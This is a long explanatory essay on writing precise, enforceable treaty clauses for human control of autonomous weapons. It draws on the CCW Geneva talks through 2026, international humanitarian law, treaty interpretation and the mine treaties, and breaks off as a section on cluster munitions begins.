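# Writing enforceable treaty language on human control of autonomous weapons

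## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the Geneva talks

Once someone has switched it on, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets by itself. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They agree that the existing law of war covers the weapons, but disagree about whether new rules are needed specifically for them and how such rules should describe the role people must still play when a machine picks the target.

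A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel Aerospace Industries has sold one, the Harpy, since the 1990s for destroying air-defence radars. Before launch, a commander decides that enemy radars in a certain valley are worth attacking, and chooses the search area, the hours and the radar signals that will count as targets. After launch, the munition detects radar emissions, compares them with the signals in its memory, turns towards one emitter and dives. Within the commander's limits, the munition therefore determines which radar is attacked and when.

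Much can change in between. An ambulance may stop beside the radar, or the enemy may have moved the radar into a schoolyard since the commander last saw a photograph of it. The commander would not know this, and a munition that detects only radar signals could not take it into account.

Lawyers have worried less about older forms of autonomy in weapons. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes older systems as operating close to their users and firing at simple targets such as incoming shells, so an operator can follow events and switch the system off. It contrasts them with newer weapons that move about more, recognise more complex targets or work together in swarms. The radar hunter falls somewhere between the two, because its target is simple but it operates far from its user. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis*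 (Lopez Conte, 2026) collects realistic cases for the UN's disarmament research institute, which ran four early-morning workshops on them for diplomats during the expert talks of September 2026.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules apply to any attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians as far as possible, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm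 would be excessive.

In the radar case, some of these rules are harder to satisfy than others. A library of signals partly helps with distinction, since military radars often emit in ways that civilian ones do not. Proportionality is harder because it requires weighing the harm to people near the radar against the value of destroying it at that time, and a radar signal carries information about neither. The duty to call off an attack can be met only if somebody can notice that circumstances have changed and still contact the munition.

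These duties fall on people and states. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online record of the talks, includes a 2019 conclusion that individuals, states and parties to a conflict remain responsible at all times for meeting their legal obligations. The chair's summary of the next round included a blunter version, that IHL imposes obligations on all of these and "not machines", but states never adopted that summary. If the munition hits a clinic, the person who launched it and that person's state may have broken the law, but the munition has not. A clause on human control therefore has to require one of them to act while they still can.

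### How the CCW works

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980. The main treaty deals largely with scope and procedure, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols and can choose which. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would most naturally be a sixth protocol, and it would bind only the states that accepted it.

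The convention has 128 parties. They meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. They also give expert groups their mandates, which set what each group may work on and for how long. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state's objection is enough to stop a proposal.

That power extends even to procedure. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted observers, so the parties held their whole annual meeting informally, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. Two years later Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the review conference, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold advocates a treaty and believes that broad support for new law achieved so little because of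 the consensus requirement.

The rule also has defenders, including states with no evident wish to stall. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, India said it valued the CCW because it brings the major military powers together with a wider membership. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out. Both statements come from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript made by speech-recognition software that the UN does not treat as an official record. Such transcripts are fairly reliable for the substance of what delegates said, but not for their exact words.

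A state joins a consensus by not objecting, so an announcement of consensus can include states that dislike parts of the text. When the experts finished in September 2026, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. That number is the treaty's entire membership, and several of those states went on to list what they disliked in the text.

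### The talks from 2013 to 2026

In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, and three followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The review conference of 2016 then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to all parties, states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups, and most of the discussion is between diplomats.

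The group's first lasting product was a set of eleven guiding principles. It drew up ten in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019, and the parties endorsed the set that year. By then the group had agreed that IHL applies in full, that humans remain responsible, and that human judgement is essential to using these weapons lawfully. It had not agreed on how much judgement is needed, who must exercise it, or when.

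The round that began in 2020 ended with a chair's summary instead of an agreed report, and in 2021 the group could not agree on conclusions. The 2022 report was short and mostly restated the law of state responsibility. The 2023 report was more practical. According to Digital Watch's summary of it, states should limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, and should train its operators. Those limits match the choices the commander in the radar case made before launch.

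Late in 2023 the parties gave the group a new task, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its ...". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the work. From 2024 he worked from a rolling text, a draft he revised repeatedly as states commented. Over three years the group spent 30 days on the work in formal session, besides many informal consultations. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opened with the proviso that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. That month the UN General Assembly, in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

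The group adopted its final report on Friday 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. The dates probably differ because the chair had proposed that Friday to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice in which a session that runs past midnight still counts as the same day.

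In den Bosch later told the parties that the report contains a working definition, called a characterization in the Geneva talks, affirms that IHL applies, and lists related prohibitions. It also requires control and human judgement in the use of the weapons, and includes measures to reduce risk and provisions on responsibility and accountability. He called the result monumental. Austria told the same meeting that it fell well below expectations, and Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for late changes that weakened it.

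The report left the next step to the November 2026 review conference. There, the parties gave the group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

### Treaties, declarations and "elements of an instrument"

A treaty creates legal duties for the states that consent to it. A party that breaches a duty commits a wrongful act, and other parties may demand that it stop and make reparation for the damage. A political declaration is a public promise without legal force, so a state that ignores it may damage its reputation and lose allies, but it has not violated international law.

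"Elements of an instrument" are draft contents for a document whose legal status nobody has settled. "Instrument" is broad enough to cover a protocol, a declaration or a mixture. The Dutch government's briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* described the mandate as a "carefully crafted formula". Under it, states that want a treaty could treat the text as a draft treaty, while states that reject one could work on the same text without conceding anything. Panama, which wants a binding protocol, said plainly in September that the elements are not binding as they stand.

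The verbs matter as much as the type of document. Suppose a text deals with how long the radar-hunting munition may search:

| Wording | Effect in a treaty |
|---|---|
| Commanders **shall** (or **must**) set a time limit for each search | A duty. Launching without a limit is a breach. |
| Commanders **should** set a time limit for each search | A recommendation. Launching without a limit departs from good practice and breaks no rule. |
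| Commanders **can** set a time limit for each search | A statement that the option exists. No conduct is inconsistent with it. |

Texts from the Geneva talks have used "shall", "should" and "can". The chair's summary of the 2020 round proposed that states "shall" ensure that an operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context. The 2023 report uses "should" for its limits on targets and duration. According to a 2019 conclusion, human responsibility "can be exercised in various ways" over a weapon's life, which is true but imposes no obligation.

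A strong verb is not enough to bind states, however. "Shall" in a political declaration makes a firm promise but creates no legal duty, so drafters of non-binding texts tend to avoid it. The words around the verb can also weaken it. One part of the rolling text introduced a list of measures that states would take "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete that phrase because it wanted the text to become a binding instrument. With the phrase in place, a reader could conclude that none of the listed measures was legally required.

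The word "must" can create a new duty or restate an existing one. Hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said how it read the word, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. It understood "must" to reflect existing obligations, and to apply to each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. It named six paragraphs as examples. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of the law on attacks and requires states to review new weapons, so on this reading the same "must" can require less of Türkiye than of a state that has joined. Türkiye added that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. Nobody has to accept that interpretation, but it is now on the record, and a later drafter who wants "must" to create a duty would be wise to say so explicitly.

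### Three positions

The largest camp, led in November 2026 by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, wants new binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), most governments at the conference held that the drafters of the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind. Many in this camp favour a two-tier treaty, which would ban some systems and regulate the rest. Austria argues that without common rules, each state will interpret the law in its own way, and these differences will erode the law they all say they respect.

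Counts of the states that support a binding instrument differ in whom they include. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating one, of which 70 were parties to the CCW and so had a say in the decision. By November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98, but included states that were merely open to negotiating. Either number would be enough to win a vote, but the CCW decides by consensus.

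A second group of states prefers non-binding guidance. In September the United States asked for more work on how existing IHL applies to these weapons, and for voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their own practice. In November it favoured voluntary norms. India wants more time to deliberate and a forum for comparing how states carry out the agreed principles, and it warns against stigmatising a technology that is still developing. States can revise guidance quickly as the weapons change, and the major powers are more likely to take part, but disregarding it is not unlawful.

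Russia holds that existing law is enough. It told the September meeting that IHL applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, that it had heard no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that such weapons could reduce harm. The core of this argument is sound. Existing law already prohibits the use of a weapon that no one can use lawfully, as the General Assembly reaffirmed in 2025, and a treaty that only repeated this would add little. But for the radar case, the existing rules contain no figure or test for how wide an area a munition may search, or for how many hours, before the commander's judgement about the target is out of date.

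The camps overlap in places. The United States also stresses existing law. Türkiye opposes a binding instrument but would accept a document that records where states agree, and Switzerland wants a binding one but is open to combining it with political commitments. Russia and Austria both spoke in favor of human control in September, but Austria wants a protocol to separate acceptable from unacceptable weapons, while Russia would let each state decide the forms and methods of control.

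## What makes a treaty obligation precise enough to enforce

Austria and Russia can both endorse human control because the phrase on its own does not specify what a commander must do. Even if a treaty required "human control" of every state in the strongest binding language, each state would still decide for itself what it had promised. A rule can be binding without being precise, so a drafter has to secure both.

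*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) places agreements between states on three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states give third parties, such as courts or inspectors, to interpret and apply the rule. An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The American-Soviet arms control treaties were binding and precise but gave third parties almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise but expressly not binding. The ozone convention of 1985 bound its parties, but mostly in general language and with no independent body to apply it. A protocol that only required "human control" would likewise be binding but general, with no independent body to apply it.

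The least precise provisions are so general that nobody can tell whether a state has complied, such as the provision in a North American trade side agreement to "provide for high labor standards". Very vague wording can also cast doubt on whether a rule binds at all, so precision and bindingness are less independent than they look. According to a US State Department manual cited by Abbott and colleagues, vague undertakings with no criteria for performance often indicate that the parties did not mean to be bound.

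Vagueness is also a bigger problem in treaties than in national law. A national court can define a term like "due care" through decades of precedent. But the states that a treaty is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading. If states refuse to create a court or an inspectorate for autonomous weapons, the treaty's wording has to be more precise.

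### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules ("do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour") from standards ("do not drive recklessly"). *Rules Versus Standards: An Economic Analysis* (Kaplow, 1992) explains the difference by when the law's content is settled. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires when applying it to what someone has done. Rules therefore usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to follow and apply. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

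An officer with ten minutes to launch a radar-hunting munition can check a clock against a time limit, but cannot work out what level of control is "appropriate" and will follow the ministry's manual instead. In Kaplow's scheme, a tribunal would later correct a bad manual. If no tribunal exists, the ministry's interpretation is final.

A precise rule is not always a strict one. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean ten below normal. A sign reading "drive slowly" would slow them down more than a limit of 55, which they already obey. Similarly, a twelve-hour operating limit would be precise but have no effect on a munition that carries only six hours of fuel.

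Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states seldom set out to break their treaties. They trace many apparent breaches to unclear wording, lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. Wording is unclear partly because drafters cannot foresee every case, and partly because negotiators sometimes hide a disagreement behind wording that each side can read its own way. Chayes and Chayes call the result a "zone of ambiguity", where even a detached observer may be unable to say whether a state has complied.

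Some states deliberately exploit ambiguous treaty language, as the Soviet Union may have done when it built radars hundreds of kilometres inside its border, although they were supposed to be near it. Others follow the letter of a treaty while evading its purpose. The GATT trade agreement prohibited import quotas, so American trade lawyers under President Nixon devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their own sales. Chayes and Chayes offer cases rather than statistics, and they concede that nobody can measure how often states comply overall. Drafters do not need that figure to see that a vague clause makes violations easier to excuse and gives too little guidance even to governments that want to comply.

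### Reading an unclear term

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, a reader must interpret the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The reader must also take into account the parties' later agreements about the meaning, later practice that shows they agree on it, and other international law that applies between them. Article 32 allows the reader to consult the drafting history to confirm the meaning, or to determine it if Article 31 leaves it obscure or produces an absurd result.

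A protocol might require that commanders be able to deactivate a munition "in a timely manner", a phrase from the Geneva drafts. The ordinary meaning is something like "soon enough to be of use". If the treaty's purpose is to protect civilians, an abort signal that arrives after impact is too late. But the rules of interpretation in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties do not settle whether a munition that checks for an abort signal only once every twenty minutes would comply.

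A reader might then look at how the parties have acted under the treaty. If several parties used such munitions for years and nobody objected, those parties would argue that everyone had accepted the weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) commended to states a set of conclusions on how to weigh such conduct. Military practice can thus weaken a vague term long after signature, without any amendment.

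If the Geneva text became a treaty, the same articles would determine how much weight Türkiye's statement about "must" carried. One state's reading counts as context only if the other parties accept it as an instrument related to the treaty. Otherwise it is at most drafting history, which readers consult mainly when the text is unclear. Clear wording therefore gives some protection against other states' recorded understandings. Translation is another risk, because CCW texts are equally authentic in six languages and the French *contrôle* can mean checking as well as commanding.

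### Who enforces a treaty, and what they need from its wording

Under the general rule that Abbott and colleagues describe, another state can bring a claim only if the breach injured it. It can do so through diplomacy or a procedure that the accused state has accepted. It may seek reparation and, within limits, retaliate. If a radar-hunting munition hits a clinic, the injured state can examine the crater and wreckage, but it doesn't have the settings the commander chose. It therefore needs a duty whose breach is visible from outside, or one that requires the attacker to produce records. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets parties suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but exempts provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people. A protocol on autonomous weapons would probably contain such provisions, which would leave the injured state with less leverage than usual.

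Inspectors need an object or a record to compare with a stated requirement, and somebody needs the authority to announce the result. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose governing body declared Iraq in violation of its nuclear safeguards agreement in 1991 and North Korea in 1993. Inspectors can check a commander's decision only if the treaty requires someone to write it down.

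States comply with treaties mostly through the statutes, orders and manuals that their parliaments and ministries produce. The officials who write these need to know which person in the chain of command has the duty.

Criminal trials demand the most precision, because a court has to show that a particular person did something the law had already defined as a crime. When states negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in Rome in 1998, the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense". In the last week of the expert talks, Sri Lanka said that guilt for war crimes depends on intent and knowledge, so if control becomes a purely technical exercise, courts will struggle to hold a commander responsible for an algorithm's failure, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another of the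 unofficial transcripts. But standards do not rule out prosecution. Ukraine reminded the same meeting that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had developed the test of the reasonable military commander.

Before a state fields a new weapon, legal reviewers check it under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I against all the international law that applies to it, not only international humanitarian law, as Ukraine noted. They work with designs, test results and plans for use, so a clause helps them if they can translate it into features of the weapon. For example, they can apply "The commander shall set an end time" by checking whether the weapon has a timer and stops when it runs out, but they have nothing to test for "appropriate control". However, the reviewers work for the state that wants the weapon, and outsiders rarely see their conclusions.

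### Five questions to ask of a clause

Anyone trying to enforce a clause by one of these routes needs to know who is bound, what they must do, to what threshold and when, and what evidence would show a breach. Delegates in Geneva argued about most of these points in the last week of the talks, often over a single word.

One draft measure allowed substantial changes to a weapon's mission if "a human" approved them. Belgium pointed out that this human might work for the manufacturer, and wanted the text to specify a human operating the system. A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security preferred "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase international humanitarian law already uses.

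The argument about what people must do centred on the word "can". The International Committee of the Red Cross observed that two of the measures required only that users "can" limit or deactivate a weapon, not that they do so. Although the United States opposes a binding treaty, it thought "can" too weak for the duty to limit a weapon's effects. Pakistan distinguished a duty of care from a duty to retain the capacity to intervene. A commander who acts diligently meets the duty of care even if nobody could have restrained the weapon, but the duty to retain capacity prohibits such a weapon.

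The drafts mostly avoided fixed thresholds. The ICRC acknowledged that they set no maximum area or duration. The United States wanted to require some measures, such as cancelling an attack, only "to the extent feasible", so the threshold would depend on the circumstances of each operation.

On timing, the chair's draft said that humans could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the use would comply with international humanitarian law. Norway thought this implied that a decision before launch was enough, although Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. Ireland proposed that humans keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that nobody can usefully intervene in an air-defence engagement that lasts seconds, and Finland said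 that every weapon reaches a point after which it cannot be stopped.

The two clauses below are invented, and the figures in the second are arbitrary.

> **Clause A.** Each party shall ensure appropriate human control over its autonomous weapon systems.

> **Clause B.** A party shall not launch an autonomous weapon system unless the commander who orders the attack has set a search area and an end time no more than 60 minutes after launch. The system shall be unable to begin an attack outside that area or after that time. The party shall record both settings before launch and keep the record for ten years.

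| Question | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The state; no particular person | The state, acting through the commander who orders the attack |
| To do what? | Ensure "control", which is undefined | Set an area and an end time, use only systems that keep to them, and keep a record |
| Up to what threshold? | "Appropriate" | 60 minutes; no limit on the area |
| When? | Not stated | Before each launch |
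| What would show a breach? | No particular fact | A missing record, or an attack begun too late or outside the area |

A commander launches the munition at 06:00, and at 08:10 it dives on a radar that the enemy has moved into a schoolyard. Under Clause A, the attacking state would argue that the commander exercised appropriate control by choosing the valley, the hours and the radar signals. The other state would argue that a commander relying on two-hour-old information has no control. Neither argument is absurd, and the Vienna Convention does not settle which is correct. Under Clause B, the state is in breach because the munition attacked 130 minutes after launch.

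Clause B is exact, but it leaves serious gaps. If the munition had instead struck at 06:40, with an ambulance parked beside the radar, the commander would still have complied with the clause, even if the attack violated IHL. A commander could also comply while drawing the search area around an entire province. The attacking state holds the only record of the settings and has no duty to disclose it.

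### The case for vague wording

Abbott and colleagues think that states usually choose imprecise treaty language on purpose. States have good reasons to do so, partly because they can agree on it sooner. In a forum that works by consensus, a single state can block a numerical limit, and governments hesitate to accept one for weapons they have not finished designing. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) found significant advantages in softer arrangements and argued that states and other actors often prefer them. Vague terms can also lead to firmer ones. Two years after the general ozone convention of 1985, states added the detailed and binding Montreal Protocol. If they had insisted on exact limits at the start, they might have ended up with neither agreement.

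General wording also lasts. A sixty-minute limit might suit a munition over a valley, but it is meaningless for a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile and useless for an underwater weapon that guards a strait for weeks. "Appropriate" control can apply to all of these, and to weapons not yet invented. Chayes and Chayes note that the North Atlantic Treaty has lasted even though its central promises are very general.

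Exact limits show engineers what to design around. Under Clause B, a manufacturer could build a munition that lands after 59 minutes and takes off again to reset the time limit. Chayes and Chayes compare detailed treaties to the American tax code, where precision creates loopholes. They add that listing some things can imply that anything unlisted is allowed.

IHL relies heavily on standards. Proportionality, for example, sets no numerical threshold. How certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful also remains an open question, according to Just Security. Armies nevertheless train under these standards, and courts have convicted people under them. A government can fairly ask why a target chosen by a machine should require a fixed time limit when one chosen by a pilot does not.

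Papić goes further in *In Defense of Uncertainty*, treating indeterminate rules as inevitable among states that differ so much, and as valuable because international law works partly through argument. Even under Clause A, a state would have to explain why its control was appropriate, and other states could challenge that explanation.

At the September talks, Ukraine's delegate said that the draft did not entirely define control and judgement, and that this was not necessarily a flaw, because leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy. But the delegate warned that states should adopt that strategy knowingly, since some actors could exploit a missing definition. Ukraine has experience with ambiguous commitments. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and in the Budapest Memorandum it received security assurances from Russia, the United States and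 Britain. Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, describes the document as purposefully ambiguous, which helped its signatories achieve significant goals. Russia later violated the memorandum by going to war against Ukraine.

Vague standards are easiest to defend when someone other than the weapon's user will eventually interpret them. The "reasonable commander" standard acquired a meaning because a tribunal tried commanders. Chayes and Chayes recommend broad standards when there is some confidence in those who will apply them. A standard alone is poorly suited to a protocol with no court or inspectors, because the state that launched the weapon would apply "appropriate control" to its own conduct.

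The argument about new technology is partly an argument for general terms, which cover many things, rather than vague terms, which have unclear limits. A drafter can make a term general without making it vague. The 1907 Hague Regulations banned "poison", and lawyers then disputed whether that included gas. The Lieber Institute's *Lexical Imperfections in the Hague Regulations of 1907* suggests that "poison, in all its forms", a broader and clearer phrase, would have avoided the dispute.

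Drafters can combine rules with standards. The European Economic Community's founding treaty prohibited firms from fixing prices together, and also prohibited agreements that distort competition in general. A clause on autonomous weapons could likewise set an end time for every attack and require the commander to stop an attack if circumstances change. An attack that ran past its end time would be an easy breach to prove, and the general duty would give other states an argument against a munition that lands just within the time limit after circumstances have changed.

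### A test for dilution

Negotiators often accuse one another of watering down a text. The charge is easier to judge by looking for a case in which the old and new wording lead to different results. If the new text allows conduct that the old one forbade, or makes optional something the old one required, the change is a dilution. If nobody can find such a case, it is probably a clarification. In September, for example, the speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute proposed replacing measures "before or during" an attack with measures "before and/or during" it, which would not require any commander to behave differently.

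If the listed measures are mandatory, which states disputed, the American proposal on deactivation would change which weapons the treaty allows. A text that requires users to be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner" excludes a munition that has no radio link and is still searching for a radar when an ambulance arrives. The United States wanted measures "to the extent feasible" to deactivate a weapon once it no longer served its military purpose. That wording would allow the munition, because the user could answer that jamming made a link infeasible and that the radar was still worth destroying.

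The United States would call this a legal correction. It argued that IHL sets no abstract time limits on how weapons operate, and it took its wording from an existing CCW protocol. A legal correction can also change the outcome of a case, but it does so because the earlier text misstated the law. That defence works if states meant the clause to restate IHL, but if they meant it to add a safeguard, the edit removes that safeguard.

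The hardest example from that week involved the number of engagements, meaning how many attacks a weapon may carry out on its own. An earlier draft had listed it among the things users should be able to limit, but the chair's new version dropped it and kept "scale of operation". Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Nigeria said it weakened the text. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" covered the number of engagements, but wanted the words back because they gave more concrete guidance.

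The old wording, if binding, would prohibit a system that carries twelve warheads and has no setting for how many it may use. Under the new wording, whether the system is prohibited depends on whether "scale" includes the number of attacks. Norway reads it that way, so on its reading nothing has changed, but a state that wants the system can now argue in good faith that "scale" means something else, such as the size of the force involved. This ambiguity does not amount to permission, but it makes a breach harder to prove. If the text became a treaty, the deletion would also be part of its drafting history. A lawyer for that state could cite it as evidence that governments had rejected a cap on attacks, and an opponent could cite Norway's statement that the remaining words already included one.

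## Wording that held and wording that failed in treaties on mines, cluster munitions, lasers and incendiaries

Older weapons treaties show how small differences in wording matter once armies have to follow them. Two treaties on anti-personnel mines, written little more than a year apart, differ by one adverb in their definition of the weapon.

### Mines "primarily designed" to injure people

The ICRC explains that most weapons need someone to aim and fire them, but the victim sets off an anti-personnel mine by stepping on it, handling it or catching a tripwire. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, as the CCW's parties rewrote it in May 1996, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed to be exploded by" a person who comes near it or touches it.

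If an army buys a mine with two fuses, a pressure plate that reacts to trucks and a tripwire that reacts to soldiers, it can say that the mine is primarily for trucks. Outsiders rarely see the design documents that might disprove this. If the claim stands, the protocol's special rules for anti-personnel mines do not apply, even though the tripwire works as well as any other mine's.

The negotiators had a respectable reason for including the word "primarily". Armies often fit anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which detonate the mine when an enemy tries to lift or disarm it. Because a person sets off the device, a definition without "primarily" might have classified every anti-vehicle mine fitted with one as an anti-personnel mine. Austria recorded that it understood the word as excluding these mines when it accepted the protocol in 1998, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's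 treaty database. But the word covers far more than anti-handling devices, and Austria's statement does not bind a state that prefers the broader reading.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which governments negotiated outside the CCW because they wanted a total ban, drops "primarily" from its definition, in the copy that UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, publishes. The drafters replaced that vague adverb with the one exception they needed, a second sentence under which an anti-vehicle mine does not count as an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device. The two-fuse mine is now illegal because it is designed to explode when a person pulls the wire, whatever else it does.

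The convention kept the word "designed", which left a dispute over what it bans. Some anti-vehicle mines have fuses so sensitive that a person walking past can set them off. Some governments and campaigners think the convention bans any mine that a person can detonate. Others think it bans only mines designed for that, so a mine meant for trucks remains legal even if it kills a farmer. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* quotes a phrase that gives the first group a little support. An anti-handling device is one that reacts when somebody tries to tamper with the mine "or otherwise intentionally disturb" it. The exception for these devices is therefore hard to apply to a mine that explodes when a child brushes against it by accident. However, the phrase doesn't address sensitive main fuses.

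Canada's implementing law goes further than the treaty. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the law covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person, so it applies to a soldier who fits a tripwire to an ordinary anti-vehicle mine. An official can prove an alteration by looking at the mine, without knowing what its manufacturer intended.

Improvised mines raised a question similar to the one in Geneva about the number of engagements. During the Ottawa negotiations, states rejected a proposal to explicitly ban improvising explosive devices for use as anti-personnel mines. The ICRC reports that they rejected it because they thought the definition already covered such mines. Without that explanation, a lawyer might cite the rejection as proof that states meant to leave homemade mines out of the ban. A deletion or rejected proposal does less harm if the record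 also gives the reason for it.

### What the protocol's numbers require

The 1996 protocol allows anti-personnel mines but limits how long some of them may stay dangerous. When aircraft or artillery scatter the mines, no more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

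If an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them activate, the protocol allows all 10,000 to be live during the first month, up to 1,000 at 30 days, and up to 10 at 120 days. To get from 1,000 to 10, the back-up has to disable 99 of every 100 mines that failed to destroy themselves.

These figures are exact, but they describe how the mines must be "designed and constructed". If deminers find 40 live mines after four months instead of 10, the army can reply that the design was sound and this batch had been stored badly. Testing the design is also expensive. To be 95% confident that it meets the one-in-a-thousand limit, an army would have to lay about 3,000 mines and find that none of them worked after 120 days. The protocol does not require anyone to run such a trial or publish the results.

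Another of the protocol's numerical requirements is much easier to enforce. Every anti-personnel mine must produce a signal on a common mine detector at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron. Anyone who digs up a mine can check this with ordinary equipment, and a single plastic mine with no metal would show a breach.

The exceptions matter as much as the limits. Mines laid by hand need no self-destruct mechanism if soldiers fence, mark and monitor the area. An army that loses the area to an enemy attack is excused from guarding it, so the protection can lapse when civilians are most likely to enter. States could also postpone the self-destruction requirements for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. It took effect on 3 December 1998, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* status page, so postponements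 could last until December 2007.

The protocol sets no such figures for scattered anti-vehicle mines. These mines must have self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", with a back-up that stops the mine once it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which it was laid. The American proposal of September 2026 on deactivating autonomous weapons used almost the same language. A drafter who is told that this is established CCW wording can reply that the 30-day limit for anti-personnel mines, in the same protocol's technical annex, is equally established.

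### How the two mine treaties have fared

The protocol has 107 parties, including Russia, which has not joined the Ottawa Convention. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that Russia has laid mines widely in Ukraine. But finding a Russian anti-personnel mine in a field does not prove a breach of the protocol. The mine might have lain inside a fenced area before the front moved, or be one of the few that the limits allow to fail. Proving a breach requires facts about the fence, the date and the design, most of which Russia holds.

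Under the Ottawa Convention, a single newly laid mine is a breach. The same report said that the research project Landmine Monitor had found Ukraine, a party to the treaty, using anti-personnel mines. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, and has not claimed that its mines fall outside the definition. Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the suspension unlawful. According to another machine-made transcript, a speaker at UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) based the same conclusion on the treaty's opening promise never to use the weapon "under any circumstances", a phrase taken from the treaty on chemical weapons. The speaker also mentioned serious allegations that Cambodia, another party, had used mines along its border with Thailand.

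The convention has not ended mine use, even among its members. Its wording has made breaches easier to recognise and has left Ukraine with a legal argument that few accept. It has also supported a great deal of practical work. Deminers destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), though not all of them in member countries.

### Cluster munitions: "all" and "at least one"

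A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Again, states that wanted to ban the weapon negotiated outside the CCW, and 107 of them adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008.

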